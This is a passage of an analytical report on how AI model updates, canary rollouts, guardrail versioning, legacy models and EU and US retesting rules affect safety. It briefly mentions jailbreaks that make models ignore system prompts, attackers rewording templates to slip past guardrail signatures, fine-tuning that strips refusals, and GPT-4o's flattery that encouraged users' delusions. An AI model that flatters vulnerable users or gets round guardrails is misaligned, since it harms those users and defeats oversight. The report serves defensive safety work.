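| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | No | No | Yes |

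A programmer who had chosen high reasoning and never left a session idle would have noticed no problems until 16 April. A colleague who kept the default setting and left sessions idle during long breaks could have had two faults at once in early April, then none, then a new one. Together, their reports would have looked like normal variation in customer feedback, which is how Anthropic first saw the reports it received. The company had begun investigating in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

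The reasoning bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Even with complaints coming in, finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

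Outsiders produced some of the most detailed evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had become less likely to research a problem before editing code. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes well.

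Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same build as customers, run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and test the effect of individual lines. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make Claude less capable. A gradual rollout would probably have helped with the word limits, because they applied to every session. It would have been less effective against the reasoning bug unless the company had looked separately at sessions that had been idle for an hour.

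### What quality faults imply for safety

Both Anthropic incidents affected the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic reported no loss of refusals or safeguards in either one, and the incidents are not evidence that Claude became dangerous. But routing, token selection, stored reasoning and system prompts also affect safety, so a fault in any of them could weaken refusals as well as degrade code.

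The bug that dropped the most probable token, for example, could have affected refusals. When Claude is about to refuse a request, the most probable first token usually belongs to the refusal. If the software drops it, Claude has to start with another token. That token may well begin a refusal too, but a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. There is no sign that this bug led to harmful answers. If it had, a test of the same weights on a different chip would not have revealed the problem.

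Safety faults may also produce fewer complaints. Programmers notice when their code stops working, and their reports helped Anthropic find the causes both times. Someone who gets instructions for a crime has no reason to report it, and a user may be happy with a chatbot that encourages their delusions.

In other ways, safety faults are easier to find. An operator can send the live system a few hundred harmful requests every day and count the refusals, without waiting for a real user to ask. It can also use classifiers to count suspicious conversations as they happen, much as OpenAI's monitoring did before the o4-mini rollback. Finding a fault depends mostly on whether the company already has a way to measure that harm.

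### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose a serious harm occurs in one of every 20,000 conversations, and an update doubles the rate to one in 10,000. The company knows the old rate, checks every conversation in the canary and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a formula for the number of conversations it needs:

N ≥ [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

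Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. The formula gives about 160,700 conversations, in which the company would expect 8 harmful ones at the old rate and 16 at the new rate.

The true requirement is slightly higher, because the formula treats these small counts as if they didn't have to be whole numbers. To keep false alarms below 5%, the company would have to wait for at least 14 harmful conversations, and it would have about a 73% chance of seeing that many. NIST reports a recommended correction that adds 20,000 conversations, which brings the chance back to about 80%.

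A service with 5 million conversations a day would collect this much data in just over three days with a 1% canary. A service with 10,000 conversations a day would need more than four years at 1%, or 16 days if it gave the update to everyone. Small companies therefore can't rely on canaries to detect harms this rare.

The example is generous in several ways:

| Situation | Conversations needed on the new version |
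|---|---|
| Old rate known, one measure, every harm detected | 160,700 |
| Strict enough for a dozen measures, with a 5% risk of any false alarm | about 293,000 |
| Old rate unknown, control group of equal size | about 371,000 |
| Detector finds 90% of harms and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 | about 3.2 million |

Most canaries avoid the third problem because the control is much larger than the canary and gives a good estimate of the old rate. The last problem is harder to avoid. With a harm this rare, even a detector that is wrong only once in 1,000 conversations produces more than 20 false flags for every real case, which makes the increase hard to detect. Human reviewers could check the flagged conversations, but they would have to read about 160 for the first 160,000 conversations.

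The second row reflects a trade-off that Google discusses. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures. If each of twelve measures has an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, a harmless update will set off at least one alarm 46% of the time, and engineers may start to ignore them. Making each test stricter prevents this but requires more data. But a canary can't detect a harm that none of its measures track, however much data it collects. If OpenAI had run its A/B test of GPT-4o on ten times as many people, it would only have become more confident that users liked the update.

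Companies can also try to predict rare harms before any user encounters them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, including prompts the model nearly always refuses. They found that the highest probability in a set of n prompts, Q, grows predictably with n. −log Q falls by a roughly constant proportion each time n increases tenfold.

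Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The logarithm of that probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 prompts that a much larger release would probably expose a serious weakness.

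When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to give a warning, but would often miss a doubling of the risk. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble what people will really ask, and it works only for harms the developer has thought of. It is useful alongside a canary release, mainly because nobody has to be harmed to produce the estimate.

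### Early users' risk and slower diagnosis

Counting harms in a canary can reveal a problem only after some harms have occurred. In the example, the update would cause about eight extra harmful conversations before the company had enough data to notice. This number doesn't depend on the size of the canary. If everyone got the update at once, the company would reach the same 160,700 conversations and eight extra harms in about 46 minutes.

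The advantage of a small canary is that it limits harm after the company has enough data to detect a problem. Suppose the company then needs three days to decide what to do and withdraw the update, roughly as OpenAI did in April 2025. With 5 million conversations a day, a full release would cause 750 more harmful conversations in that time, and a 1% canary would cause about eight. This is a strong argument for staging, especially since companies rarely recognise a problem as soon as they have enough data.

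But the people in a canary release usually haven't chosen to be there. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random 1% of users would include about 5,600 of these people, who would get the untested version first, most of them without knowing it.

OpenAI's plan to offer early versions to volunteers would partly solve this problem. Volunteers are probably more enthusiastic about AI and better at spotting its mistakes than most users, so their experience would reveal less about how an update affects vulnerable people. Leaving vulnerable people out of the first stage has the same drawback, because they would get the update later without anyone having checked how it affects them. A reasonable compromise is to test with volunteers and simulated conversations first, then release the update to a small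 random group and monitor closely for the harms that seem most likely.

A company can also decide in advance how much harm an update may do. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes a method that chooses the size of each stage so that the rollout is unlikely to exceed that limit. Apple's App Store, by contrast, offers app makers a fixed seven-day schedule. Setting a limit on harm works for lost revenue or slow replies, but it makes little sense for a model helping someone with a biological weapon, where even one case could be a disaster.

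For harms that severe, the company has to find the problem before any rollout. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. One concern was whether the model did only what users had authorised. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but warned that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Barez also argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

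Some phased releases start with a selected group instead of a random sample of the public, so they aren't canaries in the statistical sense. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the model to businesses first so that they could fix security weaknesses. This gives defenders a head start, but if those businesses had few conversations about self-harm, for example, the early rollout would provide little evidence of how the model would handle such conversations in a chat app.

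Staging can also make faults harder to diagnose, because users on different versions report different things. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. That is difficult for a company that changes its product every day and needs a week to measure each change. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that the number of overlapping changes causes more confusion than staging itself. A single canary with a proper control makes diagnosis easier, because the company knows what differs between the two groups.

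It would help if each answer came with an identifier that users could attach to a complaint. The identifier would cover the whole configuration, including the system prompt and the server group. After Anthropic announced that it had removed the word limits from Claude Code, one user reported that similar instructions were still in the system prompt. An identifier would have let Anthropic check whether that user still had the old version or had found a different instruction.

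## How does a safety fix reach every live version?

A safety fix can reach most of a model's users within a day and still take months to reach the rest. How far it spreads depends mainly on which part of the deployed system the company changes. A new filter protects everyone whose requests pass through it, including people on an old model, but people benefit from new weights only once they switch to them.

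### Five ways to repair a served system

The system prompt is usually the fastest thing to change, because the company only has to edit text. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt in April 2025 to reduce the model's flattery, before it began the rollback. A new prompt reaches everyone using the product it was written for, but not API customers, who write their own. Because the prompt applies to every conversation, a careless line can cause problems unrelated to the one it was meant to fix, as Anthropic found with its word limits in Claude Code. Prompts are also a weak defence against attackers, since a good jailbreak can get a model to ignore them.

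A classifier usually takes longer, because the company has to write rules or training data and check for false alarms. But one classifier can screen requests to a current model, a two-year-old snapshot and a customer's fine-tuned build, even if the company can't or won't change their weights. Its main side effect is blocking some harmless requests. It also doesn't cover traffic on other companies' servers until those companies install the update. Fable 5's loosened biology classifier reached cloud customers later for this reason, and a stricter one could face the same delay.

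Routing sends a risky conversation to a different model that handles it better. A company that already has a router can apply this fix to every model it offers without retraining them. The user then gets answers from a model they didn't choose, possibly with a different tone or a longer wait. Routing misses conversations that the detector doesn't recognise as risky, and API requests that go straight to the model the customer named.

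New weights take longer to release but deal with the cause, so the model behaves better even when a filter fails. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Training can also have unintended effects, and that update slightly raised the rate of factual errors on one test. New weights reach people who use the default model or a moving alias, but not those who use pinned snapshots, older models or builds that customers tuned from the old weights.

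The last option is to withdraw the faulty version, which works even if the company doesn't understand the fault. Customers' requests then fail unless the company provides a replacement. The mildest form of withdrawal is a rollback to the previous version, provided that version is acceptable. Planned withdrawals are slow because providers promise notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI can also act faster when safety or compliance requires it. Even a fast withdrawal may miss copies that other companies host.

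### Running old and new guardrails side by side

A retrained classifier may start blocking requests that it used to allow, which can break a customer's software. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco tries to avoid this. Cisco sells guardrails, which are filters that check the inputs and outputs of a customer's AI model.

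Cisco never edits a guardrail version after release. Each version is a fixed package of detection models, text-matching rules and the logic that combines their results. To release an update, engineers install a new version next to the old one, and software called an orchestrator sends each customer's requests to that customer's assigned version. If the new version misbehaves, Cisco can switch the customer back immediately because the old one is still running.

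The text-matching rules, called signatures, are the fast part of the system. If attackers start sharing a jailbreak template, an analyst can write a rule that recognises its distinctive phrases. Engineers run the new rule against all the prompts in Cisco's database and check which results change. They then rescan a large set of prompts with the complete guardrail. This is fairly quick and takes relatively little compute, because the detection models haven't changed and engineers can reuse their stored scores. After that, Cisco releases the rule to customers gradually.

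Detection models recognise a wider range of attacks, but updating one takes days or weeks. After tests on stored prompts, the new version runs in shadow mode, where it classifies live requests without affecting what happens to them. Suppose the old version flags 2,000 of a million requests and the new one flags 2,600, with 1,900 flagged by both. Reviewers then need to read only the 800 requests on which the versions disagree, 700 flagged only by the new version and 100 only by the old. Cisco can start moving customers to the new version if most of those 700 are real attacks, but if most are ordinary questions, it has found the fault before any customers were affected.

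This seems a sensible way to reconcile speed with stability, but it has drawbacks. A guardrail in shadow mode protects nobody, so customers depend on signatures until they migrate, and an attacker may be able to avoid those by rewording the template. The design also deliberately adds live versions, so during a migration two customers with the same model can have different protection. Swanda and colleagues describe their own employer's system, and they don't report how long customers take to move or how many attacks get through in the meantime.

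### Why customers stay on old versions

A company that builds software on a model often has good reasons to pin it. An insurer might have spent weeks adjusting its prompts until the model summarised claims in the exact format its database accepts. A new snapshot could be better in general but put the date in the wrong place. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching and compare the answers, speed and cost. If the product handles medical or financial questions, the customer may also need to repeat its own safety tests and have someone approve the results.

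Pinning also protects customers from bad updates. A company that had pinned a dated GPT-4o snapshot in April 2025 should not have received the flattering version. But pinning blocks fixes too, because the provider has promised not to change the weights behind a fixed identifier. It has to add protection around the old weights or persuade the customer to move to another version.

The provider could offer a new snapshot in which the safety fix is the only change, much as software companies issue security patches for old operating systems. This would probably help, but less than it does with ordinary software. Retraining a model to refuse one type of request can change its answers to others, so a careful customer would still want to test the patched snapshot before using it.

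Older models eventually stop getting repairs to their weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* defines "legacy" models as ones that no longer receive updates. Some workplaces still use them. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says business and education customers can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work to newer ones.

Fine-tuned builds are even harder to repair. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on a model once it enters its legacy period, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. If a customer then discovers that its tuned build has lost some of its refusals, it can't restore them with a new fine-tuning job on Bedrock, but it can add a filter or start again from a newer model. Models fine-tuned through OpenAI shut down on the same schedule as their base models, so customers can't keep them indefinitely.

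### GPT-4o as a legacy version

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it because people wanted it back. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described the loss of the old model as the biggest complaint about the launch. Five days later, GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users, and it stayed in ChatGPT until six months after the launch.

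OpenAI's announcements, release notes and help pages give the following dates:

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 12 August 2025 | OpenAI restored it by default for paying users |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI began sending such conversations to a retrained GPT-5 Instant |
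| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with an exception for some business and education customers |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removed the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` from its API |
| 3 April 2026 | The exception ended |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining dated snapshots in its API |

OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. But GPT-4o behaved far worse than GPT-5 in Kirgis and colleagues' simulated conversations with delusional users. The people who chose it for its warmth may have included some of those most at risk from its agreeableness, although nobody has published figures on this.

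OpenAI used routing to change how ChatGPT handled the most worrying conversations while keeping the old weights available. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. By late September, OpenAI was testing this, and some GPT-4o users had noticed and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

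Someone could therefore have talked to GPT-4o about a bad week, received one reply from GPT-5 when the conversation turned to despair, and then returned to GPT-4o. That reply could matter a great deal to a person in danger, but a user attached to GPT-4o could also feel that a stranger had interrupted.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the October change covered conversations with any model that didn't reason before answering, which would have included GPT-4o. The fix in GPT-5 Instant's new weights thus reached some GPT-4o users through the router, although GPT-4o had not changed. This protection depended on detecting acute distress, and a calm conversation that slowly builds up a conspiracy theory may show none. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o in the app did worse on conspiracies than on mania or psychosis.

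When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could have been several hundred thousand people. Only paying users could select it, so the share of them who did must have been higher. They had 15 days to prepare, although when OpenAI brought the model back, Sam Altman had promised "plenty of notice", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

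OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o in custom GPTs (chatbots that customers set up with their own instructions) for seven weeks after its retirement. Old conversations in the ordinary app moved to newer models.

GPT-4o stayed available through the API for much longer. The two remaining dated snapshots are due to shut down 11 months after the model left ChatGPT. OpenAI gave customers three months' notice, although it promises at least six on the same page for generally available models. OpenAI therefore retired GPT-4o first from ChatGPT, where a router could protect users, and left it available in the API, where Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates in May that help ChatGPT respond when risk emerges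 gradually, but a company still running a companion app on GPT-4o through the API couldn't assume that its users had the same protection.

### Different retirement dates on different hosts

Anthropic notes that Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service set their own retirement schedules. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* listed a shutdown date for Claude 3 Haiku that was four months later than Anthropic's.

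The 143-day gap that Abraham and Bucknall reported for the same model on Bedrock is not the longest. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives later dates for some regions, and an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had a gap of more than 16 months in central Canada:

| Model | Retired by its developer | End date on another host | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Google Cloud, 23 August 2026 | 125 |
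| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Bedrock, most regions, 10 September 2026 | 143 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Bedrock, central Canada, 27 November 2026 | 221 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | Bedrock, central Canada, 27 November 2026 | 494 |
| Command R, March 2024 version | 15 September 2025 | Bedrock, 19 August 2026 | 338 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Bedrock, 8 January 2027 | 156 |
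| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Bedrock, 8 April 2027 | 129 |

The Canadian developer Cohere makes Command R and identifies this version as `command-r-03-2024`. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice explaining why Cohere's date differs from Amazon's.

The gap between a developer retiring a model and a host retiring it matters if someone finds a serious flaw during that time. The developer may have stopped running the model months earlier and may no longer have engineers watching its behavior. The host can add a filter, but it usually can't retrain another company's closed model. The gap alone doesn't mean the model is dangerous. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, which gives Amazon no reason to retire them on the same day.

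Amazon's rules also limit how many people are affected. New customers can't start using a legacy model, existing ones may lose access after 15 days without using it, and the price may rise in the last months. After the end date, requests fail, and AWS doesn't move customers to a newer model automatically. This is a nuisance, but it forces customers to choose a replacement and gives them a reason to test one. Groq redirects requests for old models, which avoids the outage, but customers may then run a model they have never tested.

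Hosts could shorten the gap by adopting the developer's terms. Amazon already does this for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, by following OpenAI's notice periods on Bedrock. These include an exception for safety or compliance, so an urgent withdrawal by OpenAI should apply there too. Some customers can keep access even after a shared shutdown date, because AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the developer, and OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Those customers would need to get any later fix separately.

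### Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling downloaded weights

A company can withdraw a hosted model quickly because customers reach it through servers and have no copies to keep using. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Although this was a government decision rather than the repair of a fault, it shows that access to even a leading model can be stopped and restored.

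Nobody can make a safety fix reach every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights. OpenAI, for example, designed its gpt-oss models for teams that want to run and customise them on their own machines. If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in those weights, it could publish a corrected version and ask people to install it, but it could not disable the old version and wouldn't know who had a copy. A hosting company can remove a model from its own service, as AWS plans to do with several of Meta's open Llama models on Bedrock in March 2027, but anyone who has the files can keep using them.

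Abraham and Bucknall say that their proposals for disclosing changes apply most directly to hosted services, because the provider controls what it serves. Researchers can repeat an old safety test on downloaded weights years later, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they need for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the retired models' weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point. That would help research, but each revived model would also need up-to-date safeguards.

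### Exposure from the slowest group

A simple calculation shows how much the last few users matter. If group *i* has a share *wᵢ* of the traffic and gets the fix after *tᵢ* days, the total exposure is

E = Σ wᵢtᵢ

This measures exposure in days of full traffic. Suppose 60% of a model's traffic comes from the developer's app and gets the fix after one day. Another 30% comes from customers who use an alias and get it after seven days. The last 10% comes from pinned versions and other hosts, and gets it after 90. Then

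E = (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.1 × 90) = 0.6 + 2.1 + 9 = 11.7

The delays do as much harm as leaving the fault in place for everyone for 11.7 days. The smallest group, with a tenth of the traffic, accounts for 9 of those days, or 77%. If the service has 5 million conversations a day and the fault causes one extra harm in every 20,000 conversations, it causes 2,925 extra harms before the last customer gets the fix, about 2,250 of them in the smallest group.

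Speeding up the first group's fix from a day to an hour would save less than 0.6 days of exposure. Moving the last group after 30 days instead of 90 would save 6 days. If the company can't make those customers move, it can put a temporary filter in front of their old version. A filter that starts on day 2 and stops 80% of the harm would cut that group's exposure from 9 days to 0.1 × (2 + 0.2 × 88), or about 2 days. The total would fall to about 4.7 days.

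Real groups don't all switch on a single day. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a web hosting company, and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. If traffic on a faulty model halved every six weeks, 23% of it would remain after 90 days. Traffic would take an average of 42/ln 2, or about 61, days to leave the faulty model, so a fix that came only with the next model would leave five times as much exposure as in the example above.

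Vercel is a vendor and its figures cover its own traffic, so they may not describe hospitals or banks, which probably change models more slowly. If the figures measure shares of traffic, some of the apparent switching could come from new projects starting on new models while old projects keep the models they have.

Counting traffic works best for accidental harm, such as bad advice to someone in distress. It understates the risk from attackers, who can look for the version that still has the flaw. If anyone can open an account with the slowest host, an attacker has 90 days to exploit the flaw there, however little ordinary traffic that host gets. With downloaded weights, that period never ends. If copies that nobody repairs carry 1% of the traffic, they add 3.65 days of exposure every year, weighted by traffic.

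## Which changes oblige a developer to test again?

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer that retrains a leading model and materially changes its risks must reassess those risks before releasing the update. No American law requires as much. California requires a developer to publish a report when it substantially modifies a model, but mostly lets the developer decide what counts as substantial. It is hard to tell whether any of these rules cover changes to system prompts, classifiers and routers, although such changes can affect users as much as new weights do.

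### One model for life in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

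The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat an updated model as the same model in law, which makes retesting harder to regulate than if every update produced a new one. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training that gives it its general abilities, and includes whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, compress and merge models so freely that it's hard to tell where one ends and another begins.

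Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are therefore legally one model, and the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly are too. The provider has to assess risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions, rather than test each update as a new model. A developer can't escape this duty by calling an update minor, but the duty gives little guidance on whether a particular update needs testing. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

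### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives much more detail. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to help demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to two levels of testing.

The lighter level consists of quick evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" that each developer chooses and justifies in its own safety framework. A developer could tie these points to the calendar, the amount of training, the number of users, the computation spent on each answer, or the tools a model can use. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a risk tier in which a model can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A quick test after each update could show how close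 the model is to that level.

The heavier level is a full risk assessment. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before the model's release and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include:

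- further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer that materially changes what the model can or tends to do
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence or test methods that suggest the old assessment was wrong

If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change in the EU. After an incident, it has a "reasonable" time to finish the assessment. It can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate, and it must send the regulator an updated report with a version number and a changelog. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

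Small changes can add up under this rule, because the developer has to compare the current model with the case it made in its last report. Suppose each of five updates lowers the refusal rate for dangerous requests by one percentage point. A developer that compared each update only with the previous one might never see a material change, but after the fifth update the refusal rate would be five points lower than that of the model in the report.

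The rule covers only systemic risks, which leaves out much of the drift that researchers have measured. METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, lists four such risks that a developer always analyses: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but it doesn't clearly fit any of them. The template defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, whereas GPT-4o mostly agreed with whatever its users already thought. A regulator could argue that encouraging delusions in an app with 500 million users threatens public health, which the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions. The argument would be much harder to make for a modest rise in sycophancy or sexual content.

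### The lighter route for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can avoid some of this work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed. Broadly, the newer model must raise no materially different risks, score no higher on quick capability benchmarks, and have no known differences that could be expected to make it more dangerous.

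Under this clause, the developer doesn't have to send the regulator a new report every six months. It also doesn't have to use outside evaluators (Future of Life Institute, 2025) or publish a summary of its report (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

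The clause turns the argument that xAI and Anthropic have used to apply one model's risk judgements to another into a rule. Like that argument, it can miss changes in how a model behaves. xAI knew that Grok 4.20 cooperated more with a malicious system prompt than Grok 4 did because it had tested for this. A developer that had run only capability benchmarks could have honestly reported no known difference, so the clause would be safer if it also required a quick test of refusals.

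### When a customer becomes the provider

Different rules apply when someone other than the original developer changes a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that these duties are limited to the modification. The one-third figure is an indication of a significant change, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the final judgement depends on the case.

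Customers rarely know how much computation a closed model took to train. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines set fallback thresholds for such cases. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Few customers will ever come near it. A common estimate of training computation is

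C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is more than 500,000 times below the threshold. Yet Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples. Computation may be a fair guide to whether someone has made a model more capable, but it is a very poor guide to whether they have made it less safe.

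The threshold spares thousands of small companies from duties they couldn't meet, but it doesn't settle who should test a fine-tuned model. The Commission treats later development "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the original model's lifecycle. When a bank fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service, the training runs on OpenAI's computers but is done for the bank, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI has to assess the result.

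### American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In that report, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

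California's law doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer has to explain in its own published framework how it decides whether a model has been. If a developer then ignores its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could promise to retest after any update that raises a hacking score by five points, and California could hold it to that promise. The developer could instead write that it uses "expert judgement", which would be almost impossible to enforce.

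*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind this. AI companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives the government ways to check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California still has to make. That choice matters more for version drift than almost anything else in the statute, because a vague framework leaves it unclear which changes require new tests.

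According to the report, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, doesn't take effect until January 2027. At the federal level, the 2026 testing framework is voluntary and the bills before Congress aren't law, so neither can oblige a developer to test again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that federal legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to follow such a law.

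### Companies' own triggers

California relies on companies' frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks has some legal force. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model. It also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability, and changes in deployment that make an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples of these deployment changes are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.

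Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the most precise of the three. In 2025 it required a comprehensive assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports published every three to six months.

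These triggers mostly concern capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. They would probably apply to an update that made a model much better at hacking, but not to one that made it more willing to help with hacking it could already do. The companies also test how their models behave, as OpenAI did for each update of GPT-5.5 Instant, but these frameworks don't require them to.

The frameworks and the EU Code are also partly circular. They require a developer to test again if capability has risen unexpectedly or behaviour has changed materially, but often the developer can find that out only by testing. The Code's quick evaluations partly address this, because running them after every update would give the developer some basis for deciding whether to do more. However, the developer is free to choose trigger points that most updates never reach.

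### Four changes under three sets of rules

The differences are clearer with concrete changes. The table shows the most plausible reading of each set of rules for a model that is large enough to fall under all of them:

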